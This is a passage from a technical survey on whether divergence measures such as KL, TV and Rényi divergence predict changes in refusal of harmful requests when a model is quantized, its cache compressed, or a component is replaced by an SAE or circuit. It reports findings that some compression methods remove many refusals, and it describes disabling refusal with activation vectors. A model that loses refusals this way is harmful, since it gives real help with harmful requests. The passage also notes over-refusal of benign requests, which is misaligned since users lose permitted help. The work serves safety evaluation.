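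The inequality is useful because it holds for any event. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measures an "unsafe rate", the share of sampled replies that an automated judge classifies as real help with a harmful request. Because the judge sorts replies into two groups, the inequality limits how much this rate can change, however the judge sorts them, if the KL covers whole replies. For a set of prompts, the same formula works with the average KL per reply.

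*Towards Faithful Data Selection* (Inane, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general bound, under which the average of any measurement with a fixed range can change by at most the width of that range times $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The paper compares the models that training would produce from a full dataset and from a subset. Its example measurements include accuracy on a rare group.

KL must be very small for the inequality to rule out a change that people would care about. When Latif and colleagues switched on the written reasoning of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, the rate of unsafe final answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. The inequality rules out a rise of 9.1 points only if KL is below 0.017 nats per answer, though the actual KL in this case was probably far larger.

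The guarantee holds only for the prompts on which researchers measured KL. A small average KL on encyclopedia articles doesn't limit the KL on harmful requests. Including some harmful requests in the test set may not help much. If harmful requests make up one prompt in a thousand and the overall average KL is 0.01 nats, the average on those requests could be as high as 10 nats, which allows almost any change.

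### Why cryptographers use Rényi divergence

Cryptographers often need to show that a very small probability stays small. They may compare a real encryption or signature scheme with an idealized one, in which a successful attack would mean solving a problem that they believe is extremely hard. The proof has to show that an attack can't succeed on the real scheme unless it also succeeds on the ideal one. Bai, Lepoint and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Security Proofs in Lattice-Based Cryptography*, explain why TV is awkward here. It guarantees only that

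$$\text{success on the ideal scheme}\;\ge\;\text{success on the real scheme}-\mathrm{TV}$$

If the attack works once in a million tries, the right side is negative unless TV is below one in a million. The corresponding guarantee for Rényi divergence of order 2, with the real scheme first, is

$$\text{success on the ideal scheme}\;\ge\;\frac{(\text{success on the real scheme})^2}{e^{D_2}}$$

This bound is always above zero, so it is still informative when the attack rarely works. Bai and colleagues point out that KL has much the same weakness as TV, since its guarantee comes from Pinsker's inequality. Switching to Rényi divergence let them prove several schemes secure with smaller parameters and reduced the storage needed for one signature scheme.

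For a replaced model, the second formula becomes $v\le\sqrt{u\,e^{D_2}}$. With $D_2=0.01$, it allows the probability of a one-in-a-million event to rise to 0.1%, ten times the exact cap in the table. The formula is looser because it leaves out the case where the event does not happen.

Bai and colleagues illustrate the difference with two normal distributions that have a standard deviation of 1 and centers a small distance $c$ apart. TV grows in proportion to $c$, while the order-2 divergence is $c^2$. For $c=0.1$, TV is 0.04 and the order-2 divergence is 0.01. If an event has a probability of one in a million under the first distribution, TV limits its probability under the second to 4%, and the order-2 divergence limits it to 0.01%. The highest probability it can actually have is only about 1.6 in a million. The maximum log-ratio gives no guarantee because the ratio of the two curves grows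 without limit in the tail. An intermediate order can therefore be more useful than the strictest one.

Similar guarantees have been proposed for copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model with a "safe" model whose training data didn't include the protected work. If the maximum log-ratio is $k$ bits (a bit is 0.69 nats), no event can be more than $2^k$ times as likely as under the safe model. They also give a version for KL:

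$$v\le 2^{(1+\varepsilon)k}\,u+\delta$$

Here $k$ is the KL in bits, and $\delta$ is the chance that a sampled reply's log-ratio differs from its average by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$. To protect against a one-in-a-million event, $\delta$ must also be about one in a million. A small KL doesn't ensure this, because a few replies with huge log-ratios hardly affect the average.

Even a small maximum log-ratio limits harm only relative to the reference model. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains a protected text and asks the model to print it. The safe model will print it too, which they consider acceptable. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves, more generally, that models can meet the limit and still enable verbatim copying. Likewise, if an attack makes the original model comply half the time, a replacement with a maximum log-ratio of 0.1 may comply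 up to 55% of the time.

### From tokens to whole replies

Most published divergences are averages per token, but people are harmed by whole replies. KL between the models' distributions over replies is a sum over positions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions over whole replies and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before position $t$. This is the chain rule. A KL of 0.001 nats per token looks excellent, but over a 500-token reply it adds up to 0.5 nats. A forward KL of that size allows a one-in-a-million kind of reply to reach 39%, and a reverse KL allows about 5%.

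This could happen if all the divergence fell on the first token. Suppose the replacement's first token starts a compliant answer 39% of the time, where the original's almost never does, and the two models make the same predictions after that. The forward KL is about 0.5 nats at the first position and zero at the other 499, so the average over all 500 is still about 0.001 nats.

The expectation in the chain rule is over text sampled from the model in KL's first argument. For forward KL, researchers have to sample replies from the original model, but they can reuse them for every replacement. For reverse KL, they need new replies from each replaced model. Web text comes from neither model, so multiplying an average over it by 500 doesn't give the KL per reply.

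Text written by the original model also rarely includes what the replaced model would write after "Sure", as with teacher forcing. Forward KL therefore gives those continuations almost no weight, while reverse KL weights them by how often the replaced model produces them.

For Rényi divergences above order 1, averaging over possible beginnings of the reply is not enough. *Shifted Composition III* (2024) gives the corresponding rule, which uses the largest value over all possible beginnings instead. A maximum log-ratio of 0.1 per token could therefore add up to 50 nats over 500 tokens. That would allow an event to become about $5\times10^{21}$ times as likely, which is too loose a limit to be useful. Keeping the whole reply within 0.1 would require a limit of 0.0002 per token after every possible beginning.

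### Why samples miss what the strict measures count

At one position, researchers can calculate any of these divergences exactly from the two models' probabilities. They can't do this for every possible beginning of a reply, so they have to estimate the divergence between whole replies from samples. The order-2 divergence depends on an average of ratios:

$$e^{D_2(Q\|P)}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\right]$$

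Suppose replacing the component raises the probability of one kind of reply from one in a million to one in 10,000 and changes little else. The probability ratio for these replies is 100, so they add $0.0001\times100=0.01$ to the average ratio, which is nearly all of the divergence. But a sample of 1,000 replies from the replaced model has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the estimated divergence would then be close to zero. The maximum log-ratio is even harder to estimate, because the largest value in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

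KL estimates can also be inaccurate. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) studies the usual method, which averages $\ln(P/Q)$ over replies sampled from $P$. This estimate is correct on average but very noisy, and can even be negative. A popular alternative adds $Q/P-1$ to each term, which keeps the estimate from going below zero. However, the variance of $Q/P$ under $P$ is $e^{D_2(Q\|P)}-1$, so this version can be extremely unreliable when the replaced model makes some rare replies much more likely.

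As with per-token averages, the remedy is to calculate the next-token KL exactly at each position of the sampled replies. Amini and colleagues prove that this estimate is also correct on average and never noisier than one that uses only the sampled tokens' probabilities. The method makes KL practical to measure for whole replies, but it doesn't tighten the caps.

### Estimating the rare event directly

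Researchers concerned about a particular event can try to estimate its probability under each model instead of relying on the cap set by the divergence. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for doing this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew each input's tokens at random, for example from those common in Python code or Spanish, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's most likely next token. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would usually have missed the event.

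One approach was importance sampling. The researcher draws inputs from a distribution $r$ that makes the event more common, then corrects for this with weights:

$$\Pr(\text{event})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim r}\left[\frac{d(x)}{r(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{event}]\right]$$

where $d$ is the real distribution of inputs and $\mathbf{1}[\text{event}]$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. This fails if the researcher can't find any input that triggers the event.

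The other approach extrapolated from the model's activations. Quadratic logit decomposition, or QLD, splits each final activation into a part that favors the target token and a remainder. It then combines every such part with every remainder, as if the two were independent. It creates about 4.3 billion artificial activations from 65,536 real ones and counts how many would produce the target token.

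Importance sampling did better than QLD, and QLD did better than guessing a constant. Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because some events have triggers that nobody can find. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but estimating the hash's probability is easy. Their tests covered only single tokens under greedy decoding, and they note that the behaviors people worry about usually involve long outputs.

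They scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability $u$ and an estimate $v$, it is

$$\frac{u}{v}-\ln\frac{u}{v}-1$$

Squared error would have been nearly useless, since an estimate of one in 100,000 for an event of one in a billion is off by almost zero. The Itakura–Saito loss is proper and depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. It belongs to the family of scores built from users' thresholds, with a weight of $1/\theta^2$, so a threshold of 1% counts 2,500 times as much as one of 50%. It penalizes B's rise in compliance from 0.001 to 0.021 about 2,800 times as much as a rise from 0.500 to 0.520, compared with 21 times for the logarithmic score.

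The loss also penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. It is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which several of the methods often returned, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula before scoring them.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that this adjustment uses the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They change the threshold weight to $(\theta+\varepsilon)^{-s}$, where a tiny $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite at zero. The exponent $s$ controls the balance between penalties for underestimates and overestimates. At $s=2$, the loss is close to Itakura–Saito, and at $s=1.5$, it penalizes a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate about equally.

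They also propose a new estimator that breaks a rare event into a series of more likely ones. It starts with many activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies them, and moves the copies at random without letting them get further from producing the token than the round's cutoff. It repeats this until some activations produce the token. If it keeps one in ten activations in each of six rounds, the estimate is one in a million.

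On Wu and Hilton's test, this method beat QLD on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third when the loss treated overestimates and underestimates equally. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD won because it tends to estimate too high. That bias may suit someone checking for a catastrophic behavior better than someone deciding where to direct limited auditing effort.

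*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of a harmful reply to a fixed request, which is closer to what a company needs to know. In an ordinary test with greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. More sampling also changed which models looked safest. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more once there were over 1,000 samples per request.

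To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by adding a refusal-weakening vector to its activations. They sample replies from this version and weight each harmful one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. This method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000.

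The method could be adapted to replaced models by weighting the same harmful replies once for the original and once for the replacement, which would estimate the change in harm directly. The unsafe version would have to produce the kinds of harmful reply that either model might give, or the estimate could miss a kind that the replacement introduced.

Small changes in wording shifted the probability of harm by orders of magnitude, so one request is a poor guide to others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the riskiest request in a large set from a much smaller one:

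1. They estimate each request's probability $\pi$ of producing the unwanted output.
2. They convert it to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln\pi)$, and take the ten highest scores.
3. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of requests that score above each value. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts such a line for many distributions.
4. They extend the line to the number of requests expected in use.

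When misuse risk at 90,000 requests was forecast from 900 requests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In tests of the riskiest request, the forecasting method gave an underestimate 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. The forecasts depend heavily on which requests are in the small set, and they assume that later requests will be similar. Comparing the original model with the one containing the replacement would take two forecasts, each subject to these errors, so a small difference between them would be weak evidence that the replacement had changed anything.

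## Do the measures predict changes in capability and refusal?

Mathematical bounds limit how much a model's behavior can change at a given divergence, but they don't show how much it usually changes. Researchers have studied this mostly in quantized models, which are plentiful and easy to test. A large divergence is a useful warning that capability has changed. The evidence on refusal is less reassuring, and little of it concerns KL itself.

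### KL and benchmark scores

Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a model specialized for code. For each version, they measured forward KL from the 16-bit original on Wikipedia text and averaged the version's scores on benchmarks that included coding, mathematics, following instructions and calling software tools. The table gives rank correlations ($\rho$) between KL and the average score. A value of −1 means a higher KL always goes with a lower score, and 0 means there is no consistent relation.

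| Versions compared | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| Near-original | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| More damaged | −0.80 | −0.94 |

The 17 near-original versions of Qwen have a KL of up to 0.064 nats, and the 16 near-original versions of Devstral have a KL of up to 0.027 nats. People usually choose among these versions, but within this group KL had no detectable relation to the score. The strong correlation across all versions came mainly from heavily compressed ones, which had both a high KL and low scores.

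Nikolić and colleagues tried 14 variants of the measures, including the median and 99th percentile of KL, several forms of perplexity, the share of positions with the same top token, longer contexts, and KL computed only on replies. None had a near-original correlation stronger than 0.25 in either direction.

Nikolić and colleagues chose the cutoffs so that the correlation below them was not significant, which may have produced this result. To check, they repeated the analysis on all versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score, and found correlations of −0.07 for Qwen and −0.23 for Devstral. This check also has a weakness, because restricting scores to a narrow range weakens any correlation. When they allowed scores to drop by up to 2.5%, the correlations returned to −0.55 and −0.47.

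The samples are also small. With 17 versions, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant, so these tests could easily miss a moderate relation. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the true correlation to be zero. But someone choosing between two good versions still has no reason to trust the one with the lower KL.

### How many answers change, and in which direction

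Their explanation starts from simple arithmetic. Suppose a quantized model changes $V$ of its answers on a benchmark of $N$ questions from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and a share $f$ of these changes are improvements. Then

$$\text{new score}=\text{original score}+\frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

For example, one version might change 20 answers out of 1,000, with 8 improvements and 12 new errors, so its score falls by 0.4 percentage points. Another might change 60 answers, with 30 improvements and 30 new errors, and keep the original's score. The second version scores higher than the first even though it changed three times as many answers.

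KL tracked $V$, the number of changed answers, much better than $f$, the share of those changes that were improvements. Among near-original versions, its correlation with $V$ was 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral, while its correlation with $f$ was only −0.14 for Qwen and −0.41 for Devstral, neither significant. Across all versions, the correlation with $f$ was −0.70 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral, because changes in a badly damaged model are mostly for the worse. This extends what Dutta and colleagues found on multiple-choice tests, where flips in the two directions nearly canceled.

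KL was no better at identifying individual failures. On a coding benchmark, Nikolić and colleagues measured KL on the replies to each problem for five near-original versions of Qwen. KL was only 8% to 22% higher on problems that a version failed than on those it solved. They also paired one version with each of five others and looked at problems that only one of the two solved. The version with the lower KL on a problem was the one that solved it 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

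Nikolić and colleagues suggest that code is a hard case for KL because many different programs can solve the same problem. In mathematics, a small departure can carry through the rest of the solution. Among near-original versions of Qwen, lower KL correlated with higher scores on visual mathematics problems when the model wrote out its reasoning ($\rho=-0.51$).

### Why accuracy can hold without KL ranking the models

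A month earlier, in May 2026, Helcig and colleagues had reported a more orderly relation across seven models, with accuracy falling roughly linearly as KL rose from zero. They use this relation to work out, from a single benchmark measurement, how many bits a model needs. Their standard of a 0.99 acceptance rate generally implies a KL well below 0.01 nats. That standard is stricter than keeping 99% of benchmark accuracy, so accuracy should hold while KL stays below about 0.01 nats.

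The two findings are compatible. Suppose accuracy falls by 1 point for every 0.05 nats of KL. Versions with a KL of 0.002 and 0.010 would then differ by 0.16 points on average. Helcig and colleagues note that even an unquantized model's scores vary by about 1% between sampled runs, so a benchmark couldn't show which version is better, though both have kept their accuracy. A low KL is therefore good evidence that little capability has been lost, but KL can't be used to rank versions that all have a low KL.

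However, 0.01 isn't a general limit, since some versions of Qwen in the later study kept 99% of the original's score with a KL as high as 0.094 nats. The two groups also calculated KL differently, as Helcig and colleagues used different text and included only the original's ten most probable tokens.

How much a changed distribution matters also depends on the task. Helcig and colleagues compared two grids of allowed values for 4-bit weights, one centered on zero and the other fitted to the weights' actual range. The centered grid changed the top token more often, up to three times as often at positions where the original model was confident. On a test where a single token decides each answer, the centered grid kept 82.5% of the original's accuracy and the fitted grid kept 88.4%. Average accuracy on other tasks stayed high with both grids, which Helcig and colleagues attribute to random sampling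 absorbing the extra changes.

### Refusal can fall while text quality holds

A model could keep its accuracy and still refuse fewer harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for this in 51 combinations of model and number format, covering six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points while text quality rose or fell by no more than 2 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights. A second automated judge relabeled 11,470 replies and confirmed all nine cases.

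These results show that a company can't use text quality to decide whether to test refusal. They don't show the same for KL, because Kadadekar measured quality by similarity to reference answers and by coherence. The GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B lost 68 points of refusal while its similarity score rose by 8.5 points. Text that changed this much would probably have a large KL, since KL counts improvements as divergence. The GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-3B gives more reason to worry that KL could miss a loss of refusal, because its refusal rate fell by 21 points and its similarity score didn't change. Even there, the wording could have changed considerably without affecting the score.

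Kadadekar also tested the change in the first token's entropy, which is closer to a divergence, but it didn't separate the nine dangerous cases from the rest. This result doesn't count against KL either, because entropy depends only on how spread out the probabilities are, not on which tokens have them. If a model swapped its probabilities of refusing and complying, its entropy would stay the same, but its KL from the original could be very large.

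A screen based on the wording of refusals did better. Versions that refused less often tended to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways, and a score built from four such features flagged all nine dangerous cases and a tenth borderline one. It classed 23 of the 45 quantized versions as low-risk. However, Kadadekar fitted the score on these same versions, so it needs a test on new ones. Computing the score also requires running the harmful requests, and a company that has done that could simply count the refusals.

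### Shifts in opposite directions

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their quantized versions, prompt by prompt, in two adversarial test settings. An automated judge labeled each reply as harmful or not in the first setting, and as complying or not in the second. The table shows how the default 4-bit versions differed from the originals.

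| Model and setting | Prompts | Newly harmful or complying | No longer harmful or complying | Net change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, first | 562 | 68 | 33 | +6.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, first | 562 | 52 | 52 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, first | 562 | 18 | 27 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, second | 400 | 13 | 54 | −10.3 |

The formula for benchmark scores also applies here. In the first setting, Qwen2.5-3B changed 101 labels and Llama-3.2-3B changed 104, but only Llama's changes canceled exactly. Any measure that tracks only the number of changes would be about the same for both models.

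Human labels also showed an increase for Qwen2.5-3B, of 19.4 points, but the interval was wide (6 to 33 points) and Kaya was the only annotator. Llama-3.2-3B complied less, but its refusal rate on benign requests written in a similar style also rose by 5.7 points, so it had become more reluctant rather than better at recognizing harm.

Kaya included 8-bit versions as a control because they hardly change the model's predictions. In the first setting, they still changed the label on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, but the rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 points, which is consistent with no change. Rerunning the unquantized original on a sample of 100 prompts gave identical text, so the label changes came from tiny numerical differences that sometimes altered an early token and hence the rest of the reply. A few changed refusals are therefore not evidence that a replacement has made a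 model less safe, because the rate of harmful replies has to move by more than it does in a control.

### Does the size of the error matter, or its pattern?

A 4-bit version differs from the original by a particular rounding error in the weights. Kaya tested whether any error of that size would have the same effect by building versions with the error halved, doubled or reversed in sign, and six more with random errors of the same size. The "likelihood cost" in the table is how much lower each version's log-probability per token is than the original's, measured on the original's own replies to harmless prompts.

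| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B: likelihood cost (nats) | Qwen2.5-3B: change in harmful replies (points) | Llama-3.2-3B: likelihood cost (nats) | Llama-3.2-3B: change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the rounding error | 0.033 | +2.7 | 0.005 | −5.8 |
| Actual rounding error | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| Twice the rounding error | 0.855 | +10.7 | 0.224 | −17.8 |
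| Reversed rounding error | 0.131 | −3.0 | 0.061 | +3.7 |
| Random errors, average of six | 0.138 to 0.180 | +0.4 | 0.061 to 0.069 | −1.1 |

The random errors lowered likelihood at least as much as the real one, but the shifts they caused averaged close to zero. Reversing the real error reversed the direction of both shifts, although neither reversed shift was significant on its own. Kaya concludes that the direction depends on the specific rounding error and is not just a general response to damage.

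That conclusion is firmer for Qwen than for Llama. Three of the six random versions were made by shuffling the real error, and in Llama these lowered compliance by 4.8 points on average, nearly half the size of the shift caused by the real error. Across individual random versions of Llama, the change in compliance ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points. So an error with no special pattern can change refusal noticeably, and its size doesn't predict the direction of the change.

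Halving Llama's error reduced the drop in log-likelihood to about an eighth of its original size, but more than half of the change in compliance remained. KL should behave similarly because, when it is small, it shrinks with the square of the logit changes, much faster than the effect on refusal does. A drop of 0.005 nats would probably pass any perplexity check.

Comparisons of number formats also showed that a larger drop in likelihood does not always come with a larger change in harmful replies. For Qwen2.5-3B, the 4-bit format MXFP4 reduced log-likelihood the most, by 0.265 nats, but the rate of harmful replies stayed within a point of the original's. For Llama, the same format reduced log-likelihood by only 0.069 nats but lowered compliance by 16 points. Another format, Q4_K_M, did not shift either model significantly, and in Kadadekar's study it changed judged refusal by less than 3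 points in every model. Kaya still found nothing that predicts which versions will shift and recommends testing each one against its original.

Kaya's likelihood cost is close to forward KL but not identical, because the original model always wrote its most probable token instead of sampling. A bigger limitation is that Kaya measured the cost on harmless prompts. The results show that a small divergence on ordinary requests is a poor guide to refusal, but not how well KL would predict refusal if measured on harmful requests.

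### Compressed attention caches

The same mismatch appears when the weights stay unchanged and only the key–value cache is compressed. This cache stores intermediate results for every earlier token while the model writes a reply. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, stored the cache with fewer bits in eleven models and counted the requests that each model refused before compression but complied with afterward.

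With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%, a cross-entropy increase of about 0.03 nats. With a 3-bit cache, LLaMA-3.1 lost only 1.7% of its refusals even though its perplexity rose to 31. The size of a perplexity increase therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many refusals a model has lost.

No number of bits preserved refusals in every model. Qwen-2.5-7B lost many refusals at 6 bits, while Gemma-2-9B kept nearly all of its refusals at 3 bits and lost 91.8% at 2. Xu and colleagues argue that perplexity and refusal can change by different amounts because refusal depends on a few directions in the model's activations, while perplexity averages over everything the model represents.

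Their count includes only changes from refusing to complying, so some of the 15.2% could be chance changes like those Kaya saw in 8-bit models. A simulated 8-bit cache changed only 0.2% of Qwen's refusals, which suggests that such changes were rare on these prompts, although Mistral may differ. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-9B's refusals changed in both directions. It complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had refused, and its refusals of safe requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%. A test that used only unsafe requests would have missed the rise in refusals of safe ones.

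Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen with a 4-bit cache as the large model in speculative decoding. Its refusal rate fell from 63.2% to zero, but the acceptance rate of drafted tokens stayed within a plausible range. The acceptance rate compared the damaged model with a small draft model rather than with unmodified Qwen, so this isn't a fair test of TV as a measure of faithfulness.

### SAE reconstructions and circuits

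Tests of safety behavior with an SAE in place are scarce. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini and reported how the model did when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activation and nothing else changed:

| Benchmark | Original | With the SAE reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.80% | 66.46% |
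| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.00% | 66.25% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.50% | 85.67% |

The average of the three rose by 0.7 points, though individual scores changed by up to 3.2. An SAE's errors can evidently help on one task and hurt on another, as rounding errors do. O'Brien and colleagues give no refusal rate for this condition. Their refusal experiments strengthened a chosen feature and added the SAE's reconstruction error back, so they tested the feature rather than the quality of the substitute. The experiments also used the model without an SAE as the baseline, so they don't show how much the reconstruction alone would have changed the refusal rate.

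For circuits, *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) comes closer to the needed test. The researchers disabled a model's refusal by altering its activations, then restored the original values of 3,000 of its roughly 261,000 internal connections. The table shows how often the model refused 64 harmful prompts and, where the paper reports them, the log-odds of a refusal at the end of the prompt.

| Condition | Refusal rate | Log-odds of refusal |
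|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.8% | 4.9 |
| Refusal disabled | 6.3% | −12.6 |
| Refusal disabled, 3,000 connections restored | 95.3% | – |
| Only the 3,000 connections ablated | 20.3% | −9.7 |

Restoring about 1% of the connections brought refusal back to within one prompt of its original level. Ablating three random sets of matched size left the log-odds at 4.55 to 4.70, so the chosen connections matter. The three conditions also have the same order by log-odds as by refusal rate, which suggests that a single chosen contrast may predict refusal. But these changes are very large, and a shift of 5 points is much harder to predict. The test is also less demanding than the usual one for circuits, because the rest of the model still runs, except for what the researchers removed to disable refusal.

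The quantization study's formula for changed answers is arithmetic, so it applies to any replacement. KL's failure to rank near-original versions may be less of a problem for SAEs, because many of them do more damage. For example, Braun and colleagues compared SAEs that each raised GPT-2's loss by about 0.145 nats, well beyond the near-original range in the quantization study. If SAEs behave like heavily compressed models, KL should rank them reasonably well by capability until they get close enough to the original model for the same problem to appear.

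Results on refusal are harder to extrapolate from quantization to SAEs. Quantization spreads small errors over nearly all the weights, while an SAE puts a larger error, with its own pattern, into one layer's activations. Kaya's results suggest that the pattern of the error determines whether refusal increases or decreases. An SAE that never learned the features involved in refusing could plausibly remove them every time, so its effect wouldn't average out as the random errors did.

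### The missing experiment

No study seems to have compared KL, TV and weighted scores as predictors of changes in refusal on the same set of replacements. Fu and colleagues came close when they compared forward, reverse and mixed KL, but they used the divergences as training targets. A measure that works well for training may not predict which of several finished replacements will refuse less.

The experiment would need one original model and a few dozen replacements, including SAEs, transcoders, circuits and quantized versions. Researchers would measure each divergence on ordinary text and on harmful and benign requests, then generate replies and count refusals. They would also test random errors of the same size as each replacement's errors, to see how much of any change comes from the pattern of those errors rather than their size.

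It would also need many prompts. If a replacement changes 18% of the labels, as the 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B did in the first setting, the standard error of the change in the refusal rate is about $\sqrt{0.18/n}$ for $n$ prompts. That is 1.8 points with 562 prompts, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 1,800 prompts per replacement.

The comparison should include a signed measure, because divergences don't show the direction of a change. If the original refuses with probability 0.90, the yes/no Brier divergence is 0.0025 whether a replacement refuses with probability 0.85 or 0.95. Weighted scores can emphasize refusal, but they don't show whether it rose or fell either. The change in the log-odds of refusing at the first token shows the direction, and researchers can calculate it from the same probabilities.

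Signed measures taken inside the model have had mixed results. Kaya measured how far each version shifted the activations along a direction associated with refusal. Across 14 versions of Llama-3.2-3B, this shift had a barely significant rank correlation of −0.54 with the change in compliance. Across 15 versions of Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation was −0.44 and not significant, and several versions shifted the activations almost as far as the 4-bit version did without complying more often.

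## Which tokens, inputs and ablations to average over

A small divergence predicts refusal poorly, perhaps partly because of where researchers measure it. Kaya, for instance, measured the drop in likelihood on harmless prompts but the change in behavior on adversarial ones. Some researchers think such choices matter more than the choice between KL, TV and the other measures.

In the framework of *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, a divergence only assesses each comparison, so researchers must also choose the comparisons and a rule for aggregating the results. For a replaced model, each comparison is a token position in a particular text under a particular ablation, and researchers usually take the mean over all of them. The paper analyzes eight tests for explanations that score or select a model's input features, and seven of them also take the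 mean. But the framework allows any rule under which a better result on one comparison never makes the total worse, including the maximum and the 99th percentile, so the choice of the mean also needs justification.

### The first tokens of a reply

Suppose the original model begins a refusal with probability 0.95 and the replaced model with probability 0.10, and nothing changes after the first token. If the only alternative is to comply, forward KL at that token is

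$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.10}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.90}\approx 2.0\text{ nats}$$

Over a 500-token reply, the average KL is $2/500=0.004$ nats per token. One of Helcig and colleagues' quantized models had the same average and an acceptance rate above 99%. Summing KL over the reply's tokens, as in the chain rule, gives 2 nats again.

Refusal seems to depend mostly on a few early tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared chat versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with their base models, measuring KL at every position on the same harmful answers to 330 requests. KL was much higher at the first few tokens than later, so safety training had mainly changed how replies begin.

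The chat models' refusals also almost always began with the same few phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests. One of its refusals was 325 tokens long, so the first three tokens would make up less than 1% of an average over that reply. But the opening largely determines the rest of the reply. The base Llama model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its replies with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on which of five phrases they used.

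Qi and colleagues measured the effect of safety training, not of replacing a component. But if a replacement undid this training, most of the divergence would probably occur at the same few positions.

The number of positions that matter depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe replies. At positions 20 to 100, the average suppression was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with a method that trains in stages. A replacement could therefore damage the model trained in stages well after the first token. Plotting KL by position avoids guessing which positions matter, but it takes many prompts because each reply has only one token at each position. For example, 1,000 replies of 500 tokens contain 500,000 tokens but only 1,000 first tokens.

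### Prompts on which a circuit fails

An average over prompts can hide failures in the same way. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested published circuits for three tasks: the naming task, completing the documentation of Python functions, and the "greater-than" task of giving a year later than the one in the prompt. It replaced activations in the rest of the model with those from a second prompt and measured forward KL from the full model.

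For each task, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 second prompts, which gave a million pairs. They also ran a milder test in which the second prompt matched the first more closely, as it had when researchers originally found the circuits. In the naming task, for example, the matched prompts shared the same place and object. The results, in nats, were:

| Circuit | Second prompt | Average KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
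|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Naming | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Python documentation | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
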